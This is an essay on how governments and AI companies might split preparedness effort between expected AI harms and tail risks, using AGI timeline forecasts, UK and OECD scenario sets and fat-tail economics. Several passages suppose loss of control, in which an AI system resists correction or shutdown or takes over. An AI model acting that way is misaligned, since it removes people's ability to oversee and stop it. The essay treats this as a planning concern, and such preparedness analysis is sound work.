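# Dividing preparedness effort between the median AI scenario and its tails

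## What has to be divided, and who divides it

Governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have limited money, staff and time to prepare for its effects. Some of that effort goes to problems they expect, such as job losses, fraud and everyday system failures. Some goes to outcomes that are unlikely but would do enormous damage, such as a cyberattack that cripples a country's hospitals or power supply, a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that is causing harm. Pandemic and war planners have long faced the same problem of how much effort to give to expected events and how much to unlikely, severe ones.

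A ministry with twelve officials working on AI would have roughly 2,600 working days a year to divide. Voice-cloning scams, job losses in call centres, and agency chatbots that give the public wrong advice about benefits every few weeks would be enough to fill those days. Planning and rehearsing a response to an AI system that has escaped control, and finding out who has the authority to cut off a data centre, might take three of the twelve officials, and the fraud guidance would then come out months late. An AI company faces the same choice with its engineers, who can handle reports of customers misusing its products or build the means to shut a model down in an emergency.

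The British government faced both kinds of problem on the afternoon of 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to a committee of MPs. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Officials could count these attacks, but the passages Burnham read from the letter gave no date or probability for AI outpacing human control.

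### Base case, median and tail

A base case is the future that an organisation assumes when it writes ordinary plans and budgets. It is a choice, and can be a bad one. A median scenario is the midpoint of a forecast, with half the probability on either side. For a date, it is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. An organisation can sensibly choose a base case that differs from the median, although planners often treat the two as the same. For example, a finance ministry might assume slower AI progress than the median forecaster expects because all its other projections do.

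A median also exists only where futures can be ordered on a single scale, such as dates, deaths or cost, and whole stories about the future can't be ordered that way. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures running from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off" and deliberately omits their likelihoods. The third, "Augmented Growth", is in the middle of the list, but that does not make it the median.

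A tail scenario is a future far from the middle of the range. An unusually mild future is also a tail, but planners mostly use the word for unlikely outcomes with severe harm. "Unlikely" is relative here, because when a range holds many futures, even the most likely one may have only a small share of the probability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that the most probable scenario is unlikely to arrive as predicted, or at all.

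Many forecasts are about when transformative AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it for a philanthropic funder as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed tests was whether a system could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The system would not have to think as people do, and one with fairly narrow abilities could qualify if it sped up science enough. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), offers other markers, including AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, since those that mature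 afterwards will probably run into severe disruption.

Other forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Transformative AI may arrive later than AGI, since companies may take years to put a capable system to use.

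### When it arrives and how badly it goes

In AI planning, "the tail" may mean the early end of a range of arrival dates or the catastrophic end of a range of outcomes. Powerful AI could arrive early and do little harm, and a criminal group could cause a disaster with AI that falls well short of transformative.

GO-Science treats the pace of AI capability as one uncertainty among six, with security and job displacement as separate ones. AI progress slows by 2030 in both its "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios. Security measures contain most harms in "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" they struggle to contain many of them, and AI displaces a considerable number of workers. A department that tracked only the pace of AI progress could not tell which of these two scenarios it was in.

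The ranges are still linked. In "Take-Off", the fastest of the five scenarios, misaligned systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) pose severe risks, and competing developers give safety a lower priority. Ord's argument for hedging against early arrival rests on a similar link, that it would come "while we are least prepared". It is unclear how strong the link is. GO-Science built its scenarios to contrast with one another, so the lack of a fast and safe future among them is weak evidence that such a future is improbable. Late arrival also has its own difficulties. Ord suggests that by 2035 the leading companies and the source of chips could be different, and the public could have stopped listening to people who warned of something sooner.

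Preparing for transformative AI to arrive early takes different measures from preparing for attacks that could come at any time. A ministry that hires its model testers two years sooner is better prepared for early arrival, but it has done little for a hospital that loses its records to an attack next month. Offline backups help that hospital regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

### The resources and their owners

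Money is the easiest resource to count and usually the easiest to move. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI (the most capable models), for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million covers both defence against current attacks and tests for dangers that may never appear, so outsiders cannot work out the split from the headline figure.

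Expert staff are harder to find at short notice. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, AI companies want to hire the same people, and training new ones takes years. Legal powers also take time, and an authority needs them before the emergency. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would bring data centres under its rules. Parliament had not yet passed the bill when attackers hit the welfare department that autumn, and the bill did not cover government services. Ministers have now promised to review whether it should.

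Computing time matters mainly inside AI companies. A processor running safety tests cannot also train the next model or serve paying customers, so safety research competes with the work that earns the company money.

Leaders' attention is often the scarcest resource. A government can borrow money and recruit staff, but a prime minister or chief executive has only so many working hours. Other resources also depend on that attention, because a bill needs a minister to push it and a budget line needs someone senior to defend it. Burnham will chair his new Cabinet committee on AI himself, which will take hours he can't spend on other subjects. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses fictional emergencies to probe the US federal government's readiness. In one of them, national security officials have heard that AI-driven research could run out of control. They don't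 dismiss the idea, but they rank it below threats they are already monitoring, such as China and AI-enabled weapons. The scenario cannot prove anything about real officials, but it describes a failure that more information would not fix.

Standing rules also limit which risks get attention. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the UK leaves emerging risks out of its National Security Risk Assessment if they lie more than two years ahead or if assessors judge them less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasts put severe AI risks well above that likelihood, so the two-year limit is probably what excludes them. An official who applies it decides part of the division of effort without debate.

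No single body controls all of this. Legislatures grant powers, finance ministries grant money, and company executives assign processors. They also want different things. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently. Ord urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against AI arriving early, but he suspects that the professionals already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival. He is unsure, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once. A ministry's best split depends partly on what others are already covering, which it often has to guess.

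### Prevention, preparation and response

Prevention makes a harmful event less likely. Preparedness consists of the plans, people, powers, supplies and exercises that an organisation puts in place before an emergency to make a response possible. Response is what people do once the emergency has begun, using whatever is in place by then. Wasil and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" more broadly, to include prediction, detection and prevention. For budgeting, it helps to keep prevention separate, because its aim is to stop the event from happening, and a response plan is useful only if the event happens anyway.

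Suppose a foreign state wants to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Prevention here means security at the developer. Preparation might include a hotline whose staff understand AI, a decision on which agency leads, and a drill to test these arrangements. Response would mean tracing copies and warning likely targets. Wasil and colleagues think a leak could badly undermine the government's ability to respond, which is a reason to put most of the effort here into prevention. With attacks on hospitals, by contrast, there are so many hospitals and attackers that some attack will succeed, so a well-rehearsed recovery is worth a great deal.

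Work on preventing AI harms can also help with preparing for them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a safety engineering method to trace how the controls around an AI system could fail. The analysis produces loss scenarios, which describe how a particular harm could come about. The paper proposes that AI companies share these scenarios with government bodies for use in response plans and tabletop exercises. It also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which judged in 2025 that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years.

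### Measures for many futures and measures for one

A no-regret measure helps in nearly every scenario and does little harm in any. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination as investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Tail insurance helps only in the most severe scenarios. Examples include a stockpile of protective suits for an engineered pathogen and a rehearsed procedure for shutting down data centres across several countries. The value of other measures depends on when transformative AI arrives, as with strict safety rules introduced in a hurry, which make sense if it is coming soon, or a wait-and-see policy on retraining workers, which makes sense if it is not.

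The argument for preparing for a range of scenarios is that capabilities built for one rarely work well in another. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes how British departments can act on this by testing a plan against each of the five GO-Science scenarios and picking out the actions that recur.

Broad measures have a weakness, though, which is their lead time, the time between deciding to build a measure and being able to use it. Expertise and international forums take years to build. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, so a measure that looks safe in every future may fail in the earliest one. In an August 2026 interview that Robert Wiblin summarised, Ord says governments should hedge against early AI and also start on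 the institutions and treaties that take longer to build. That is reasonable, but the same few officials would have to do both.

### Two opposed worries

An organisation that prepares only for its base case is unready whenever that case turns out wrong, which will happen often when the range of futures is this wide. Ord fears that ministers who hear experts disagree will feel free to keep whichever timeline suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. He thinks waiting for the evidence is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until it is too late for anything but crude responses. Sarma and colleagues set out the cost comparison behind this view. If transformative AI reaches an unready country in the early 2030s,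 developers may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s has paid early for expertise and monitoring that it would have wanted anyway.

Sarma and colleagues give equal space to the opposite worry, that planning for extremes leaves too little effort for present problems. Officials who work on speculative scenarios are not working on the fraud and job losses that people already suffer. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones, obstruct open-source developers and keep defenders from using the tools they have. These harms are easy to underrate beside a vivid catastrophe because they are spread thinly and appear late, and because nobody can count the research that a bad rule discouraged. The argument from catastrophe also has no stopping point, since a large enough possible harm justifies more spending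 however much the organisation has already spent.

The division depends largely on how far work on the median scenario overlaps with work on the tails. After the attack on the welfare department, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, which should help against this winter's criminals and against something much worse later. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions like this. Their advice is sound, but it doesn't help the ministry with twelve officials decide whether three of them should spend the year rehearsing for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

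## Describing the base case and the tails

Before the ministry with twelve officials can divide their time, it needs a list of possible futures, with a likelihood for each where one is available. It can start from published forecasts for arrival dates. Most of the good ones spread probability over many years, so the ministry has to decide which part of the spread is the base case and which parts are tails.

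### Reading a skewed forecast

Toby Ord's Forethought essay reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice among people who expect powerful AI soon. The forecast gives probabilities for when there will be an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028, then declines over several decades. This shape is right-skewed, so summary numbers such as the mode and median differ.

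The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28%, the next gets 35%, the one after that gets 13%, and all later terms together get 24%.

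The mean, which averages every possible date weighted by its probability, is the least useful summary here. Suppose the first three blocks fall on average in 2028, 2031 and 2035. If the last 24% averages 2050, the mean is about 2035, and if it averages 2070, the mean is about 2040. The median stays at 2030 in both cases. The mean mostly reflects how late the late cases are, and anyone who gives some probability to "never" has no mean date.

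A government that planned only for the most likely term, 2029 to 2033, would leave out 65% of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast. It would have a 28% chance of being caught before its plan was ready and a 37% chance of finishing early, perhaps by decades. The 2029–2033 term can still be a sensible base case if the government also lists the earlier and later periods as tails and has somebody work on them. Whether the early period deserves more than 28% of the effort depends partly on leverage, meaning how much a given amount of effort improves the outcome if that period is the right one.

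The forecast also changes as time passes. Suppose January 2029 arrives without such a system and nobody has learned anything else. The remaining 72 points of probability then become 100%, so the 2029–2033 term rises to 49%, the next term to 18% and everything later to 33%. The median moves from 2030 to just after January 2033. A year without such a system therefore pushes the median later even if the original forecast was good, and a minister who hears that "the experts have moved the date again" could easily mistake this for a failure of the forecast.

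### Why the range is wide

Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He keeps the range this wide for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Second, individual forecasters are themselves unsure. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same shape and overlapped a great deal.

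Ord says that combining the three curves into one is a reasonable choice for a planner. A mixture, which weights each forecaster's probabilities and adds them up, keeps the tails. Averaging the medians loses them because it gives only a single date.

The argument assumes that the forecasters are about equally reliable. If one group has made the same mistake year after year, a planner should shift the whole curve as well as widen it.

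### What the forecasters are dating

Much of the spread between published dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use, was 69 years later, in 2116. Rewording a question without changing its definition can move the date by ten to fifteen years. In a survey one year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

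The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The institute counts a commercial system as AGI only if it beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel agrees that it has done so.

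| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | One AI system matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 |
| AI researchers in 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers in 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
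| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as defined above | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as defined above | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The condition in the last two rows is easy to miss. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and then dated it on the assumption that it would, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The date at which these experts think AGI is as likely as not therefore lies between 2050 and 2065, and probably in the late 2050s. (The sum is approximate, because it combines the middle answers to two separate questions.)

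Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the two dates. Kokotajlo's date is twenty years earlier than the institute's, even though his event requires more skill because it compares AI with top experts instead of good professionals. Price and public availability account for some of the gap, and the rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

If a planner sets aside the differences in definition and gives equal weight to Kokotajlo, Ord and the institute's experts, the average of their medians is 2039. But averaging their probabilities gives a chance of one in four or a little higher by early 2031, when Kokotajlo's forecast has passed 50%, Ord's stands at about 20%, and the experts' might be 5%.

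### The autumn of 2026

All of these forecasts are more than six months old. Benjamin Todd, a member of the institute's panel who writes about AI careers and forecasts, reviewed recent predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

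Todd's errors about what AI can do were all in the same direction. The forecasters did better on its economic effects, since most expected little change in growth or employment by now and there has been little. This is a reason to move the early end of the range closer for capabilities but to change dates for mass unemployment or full automation much less.

A larger jump came in November. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had judged in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in that scenario. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, then estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's revised forecast in response. All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo,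 now think it likely that 2027 will bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the group also sees a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In the forecast that Ord reproduced, the chance of the same event only reached 10% during 2027. The new figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A government can't simply copy them into its base case, because it might slow development itself.

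Tadepalli, who had earlier endorsed most of METR's findings, thinks people have over-reacted. METR measured how fast AI is speeding up AI research, but he argues that expert ability in every field may depend on things that faster research doesn't supply, such as data from work outside AI. This is a strong point, since METR's estimate doesn't cover other fields. He also suspects that much of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments. Forecasters have sometimes moved together and then moved back. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows them shifting earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The November evidence justifies putting a good deal more weight on the next two years, but it leaves the late tail in place.

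### Scenario sets

Forecasters can assign probabilities to when an event will happen, but they have much more trouble doing so for a whole state of the world, such as one in which AI is cheap, badly secured and mostly Chinese. Governments describe such states with sets of scenarios, which show how several uncertainties might combine and usually don't include probabilities.

GO-Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Its analysts compared every pair of outcomes and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most varied and informative. For the June 2026 edition, the office kept the framework, added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and rewrote the scenario stories. The scenarios assume no intervention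 by the British government, so that departments can test policies against them.

Scenarios chosen this way are good for testing plans, but the share of them that include an outcome doesn't show how likely it is. AI progress slows in two of the five, which doesn't mean a 40% chance of a slowdown, because the voters were choosing for contrast. Selection can also skew a whole set. The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of the earlier edition, its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which it wrote quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. An official who took the middle of that set as a base case would have had a pessimistic one. The office added "Augmented Growth" in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

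The OECD took a narrower approach. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They draw on published research, expert interviews and past trends, and rate AI in each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotics. Eight variants cover uneven progress, such as AI that is highly capable at computer tasks but poor at physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios.

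The four scenarios lie on a single scale, so a planner could put probabilities on them and find a median, which isn't possible with the five British stories. They have also aged quickly. The evidence behind them stops in October 2025, and in "Progress Stalls" AI remains at about that level until 2030. By September 2026, AI had more than doubled its end-of-2025 score on the mathematics test that Todd tracked. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level, with more capable tools available to fraudsters and hackers, so a planner who wants a slow-progress tail has to start it from that higher level.

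Sarma and colleagues recommend combining the two methods by asking forecasters what would happen under particular conditions. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell much about whether acting would change that chance.

### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to disasters in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panel members' judgments of several harms, in some cases separately for slow and rapid AI progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work in the rapid one.

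The milder end of the range is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Assuming such an event occurs, both expert groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Combined with their estimates for 2050, these answers imply an overall chance of about one in six by 2031 and one in three by 2035. Respondents most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. For a health or energy ministry, such an event belongs close to the base case.

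Some harms are expected to grow whether AI progress is slow or rapid. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

At the far end is a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's chances depend heavily on the pace of progress:

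| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the gap between the columns to faster progress leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

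Forecasters differ enormously on the likelihood of human extinction and comparable disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an experiment that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned participants, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the organisers sought out disagreement, these figures show how far apart informed people can be but are weak evidence of how many hold each view. The split seems confined to the extremes, since superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about the 50-death event.

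Track records have not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Todd's review counts against the superforecasters on the speed of AI, but being wrong about mathematics scores doesn't show that someone is wrong about extinction.

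A planner can't settle the matter by averaging the two estimates either, because the result depends heavily on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which people often use for numbers of very different sizes, is about 1.5%. It is more honest to keep both estimates and see which decisions depend on the choice between them.

### Misusing the numbers

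The most common mistake is treating a median as a prediction, and forecasters encourage it when they name one year. Ord notes that a listener who hears "four years" understands something like three to five. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away.

Scenarios have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who worked on the scenario, explained that it followed Kokotajlo's modal year, that his median was already 2028, and that readers might treat it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Many news outlets still reported it as a firm prediction. Ord worried that the subject would lose credibility when 2027 passed uneventfully. After November, an uneventful 2027 looks less certain, but the worry applies to any year that forecasters put in a title.

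Wide disagreement also makes it easy to pick a convenient date. A labour ministry that wants to postpone a retraining scheme can cite 2116, an agency that wants emergency powers can cite 2027, and both dates come from serious people. Ord's mayor under the volcano made this mistake with a single probability, and a ministry with many forecasts has more to choose from. Picking a convenient date is harder if officials write down the event they are planning for and the weight they give each forecaster before they start on the budget.

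A third mistake is to call an event a tail because it sounds extreme, when many people close to the technology expect it. In "Take-Off", the most drastic of the British scenarios, leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds that AI will reach that level by the end of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

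Insiders may be wrong, and polls of them lean early because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on it. But Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, which limits how much a planner can discount their forecasts for this bias. A ministry can reasonably keep expert-level AI in 2027 out of its base case, but it should put the probability in the tens of per cent and plan accordingly. Catastrophe is a separate entry on the list, and the median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%, even assuming rapid progress.

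## Splitting a budget when probabilities can be estimated

A planner who is willing to put a probability on each scenario can calculate how to divide effort between them. The calculation also depends on how much harm each scenario would do and how readily extra effort would reduce that harm. Both are usually harder to estimate than the probability. The method is ordinary economics, and the ministry with twelve officials can illustrate it.

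### Equal returns from the last week

Suppose one more week of pandemic planning would prevent more expected harm than one more week of fraud work. The ministry should then move weeks from fraud to pandemics until an extra week would prevent the same expected harm in every scenario, after which no further move helps. The benefits even out because returns diminish. The first weeks of pandemic planning might reveal that nobody knows who can order a laboratory to close, while the fiftieth might improve the wording of a plan that already works.

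Getting from this rule to actual shares takes an assumption about how fast returns diminish. A common choice is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of effort removes the same amount of harm, so going from one official to two achieves as much as going from four to eight. Let p be the probability of a scenario, L the loss if it happens, t its tractability (how readily effort reduces the loss) and x the effort it receives. The expected harm prevented is then p × L × t × ln(x), and one more unit of effort prevents about p × L × t ÷ x. Call p × L × t the scenario's weight, w. The last unit does equal good everywhere only if w ÷ x is the same for every scenario, which means that effort must be proportional to weight:

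share of scenario i = wᵢ ÷ (sum of all the weights)

A scenario's leverage is its loss times its tractability, and its weight is its probability times its leverage. The figures below are invented, and losses are given as multiples of the base-case loss.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Tractability | Weight | Share | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 39% | 4.7 |
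| Severe | 0.15 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37% | 4.4 |
| Extreme | 0.05 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 24% | 2.9 |

The base case has 80% of the probability and gets 39% of the effort. The extreme case has 5% of the probability but gets nearly three officials, because its loss is a hundred times larger, even though effort is only a tenth as effective at reducing it.

The effort in the formula includes what other bodies already do. If eight officials elsewhere in government worked on base-case problems, the combined staff would be twenty, and 39% of them, or 7.8 people, should work on the base case. The eight would already cover that, so the ministry should divide its own twelve between the severe case (7.2) and the extreme one (4.8). If it applied the percentages to its own staff alone, it would duplicate work done elsewhere.

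A measure that helps in more than one scenario gets the sum of those scenarios' weights. An emergency team that was fully useful in all three scenarios would have a weight of 2.05, against 0.80 for a team that helped only in the base case. Even if the general team were half as effective in each scenario, its weight would still be higher, at 1.03.

### The numbers that move the answer

Small changes to the extreme case produce very different ministries.

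| Change to the example | Base case | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Extreme loss is 1,000, not 100 | 12% | 11% | 76% |
| Extreme probability is 1%, with the rest moved to the base case | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Extreme tractability is 0.01, not 0.1 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Base-case loss is 2, not 1 | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| Returns diminish more slowly (square root) | 44% | 39% | 17% |

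Nine of the twelve officials work on the extreme case with the larger loss, and fewer than one does with the smaller probability. Nobody can rule out either figure for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, since no such event has happened. Doubling the base-case loss would be a large error for something officials can count, such as fraud, but it only lowers the extreme share from 24% to 18%. The split therefore depends most on the numbers with the least evidence. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150 on the chance of an existential catastrophe, while the table shows the effect of a factor of five.

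The assumption about returns matters less, at least in this example. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the scenario with the larger weight gets a more than proportional share. If returns did not diminish at all, the whole ministry would work on the base case, because 0.80 is slightly more than 0.75.

Logarithmic returns also imply that every scenario with any weight gets some of the budget, but in practice some work has a minimum size. If a ministry's calculation assigns 0.7 of an official to running a national shutdown exercise, the ministry should either pay for a team large enough to run it or leave the job to a body that has one.

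### How far out to look

The example stops at a loss of 100, and a planner could reasonably question that cutoff. The split depends on how many extreme scenarios the official includes. Suppose the ministry adds a fourth scenario with a loss of 1,000, a probability of 1% taken from the base case, and a tractability of 0.1. The share going to everything worse than "severe" rises from 24% to 49%. Adding a fifth scenario, with a loss of 10,000 and a probability of 0.2%, raises it to about 70%.

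Whether this happens depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, it falls exponentially or faster, and beyond some point the remaining outcomes are too unlikely to matter. In a fat-tailed distribution it falls more slowly. The standard example is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in loss cuts the probability by the same factor. If a loss ten times larger is always ten times less likely, each new row adds as much expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

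The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that planners should expect fat tails whenever they are unsure how a system works. Suppose future changes in living standards follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that the true width is larger than the estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data makes the tails less important, but no finite amount removes them.

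Poor people value an extra pound more than rich people do, and in the standard formulas that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get larger, the value of a little extra consumption therefore rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power law. Because the value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite, and by a cost-benefit analysis it would be worth giving up almost anything today to secure it. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

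Weitzman did not think anyone should act on an infinite number, so he set a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If it values its survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's living standard, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. This makes the answer finite, but heavily dependent on a floor that nobody knows how to measure. He allowed one exception, for cases where solid prior knowledge limits the total damage. Such a limit exists for a ransomware attack on one hospital group but may not for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control.

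William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that tails can matter a great deal but thought the theorem applied to few real problems. In his simplified version, the result is infinite only if people's risk aversion, measured on a standard scale, is at least one more than the exponent that describes the tail, where a larger exponent means a thinner tail. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15% it was about 4.2, so risk aversion would have to exceed 5. For falls of more than 70% it was about 2.4, so risk aversion would have to be at least 3.4. Weitzman himself took 2 as a plausible value for risk aversion.

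This is good evidence against an infinite answer for the kinds of disaster in the data, which are mostly wars and commodity shocks. It is weaker evidence about AI. A collapsing country can usually trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but a disaster that struck every country at once would remove that help. The tail also got fatter among the worst cases, which matter most here.

Nordhaus also noted, more usefully for a budget, that the dismal theorem leaves out policy. If nothing a government can do would prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which policy is best, however terrible they are. The allocation formula accounts for this through tractability, so a ministry that adds a row for an unstoppable disaster should give it a tractability of zero.

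He also described a test that officials can run. A building code might keep houses 100 metres from a fault line because it considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. The planners then repeat the analysis with a cut-off of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance settles, they can adopt it, but if it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, no best policy exists. The invented ministry fails this test because its share for the worst cases went from 24% to 49% to 70%. An official who sees this should report that the figures cannot support a single split, and state which cut-off produced the number used.

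Weitzman and Nordhaus never fully settled the matter. In a later exchange with Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details critics had focused on.

### How much a country should spend on AI risk

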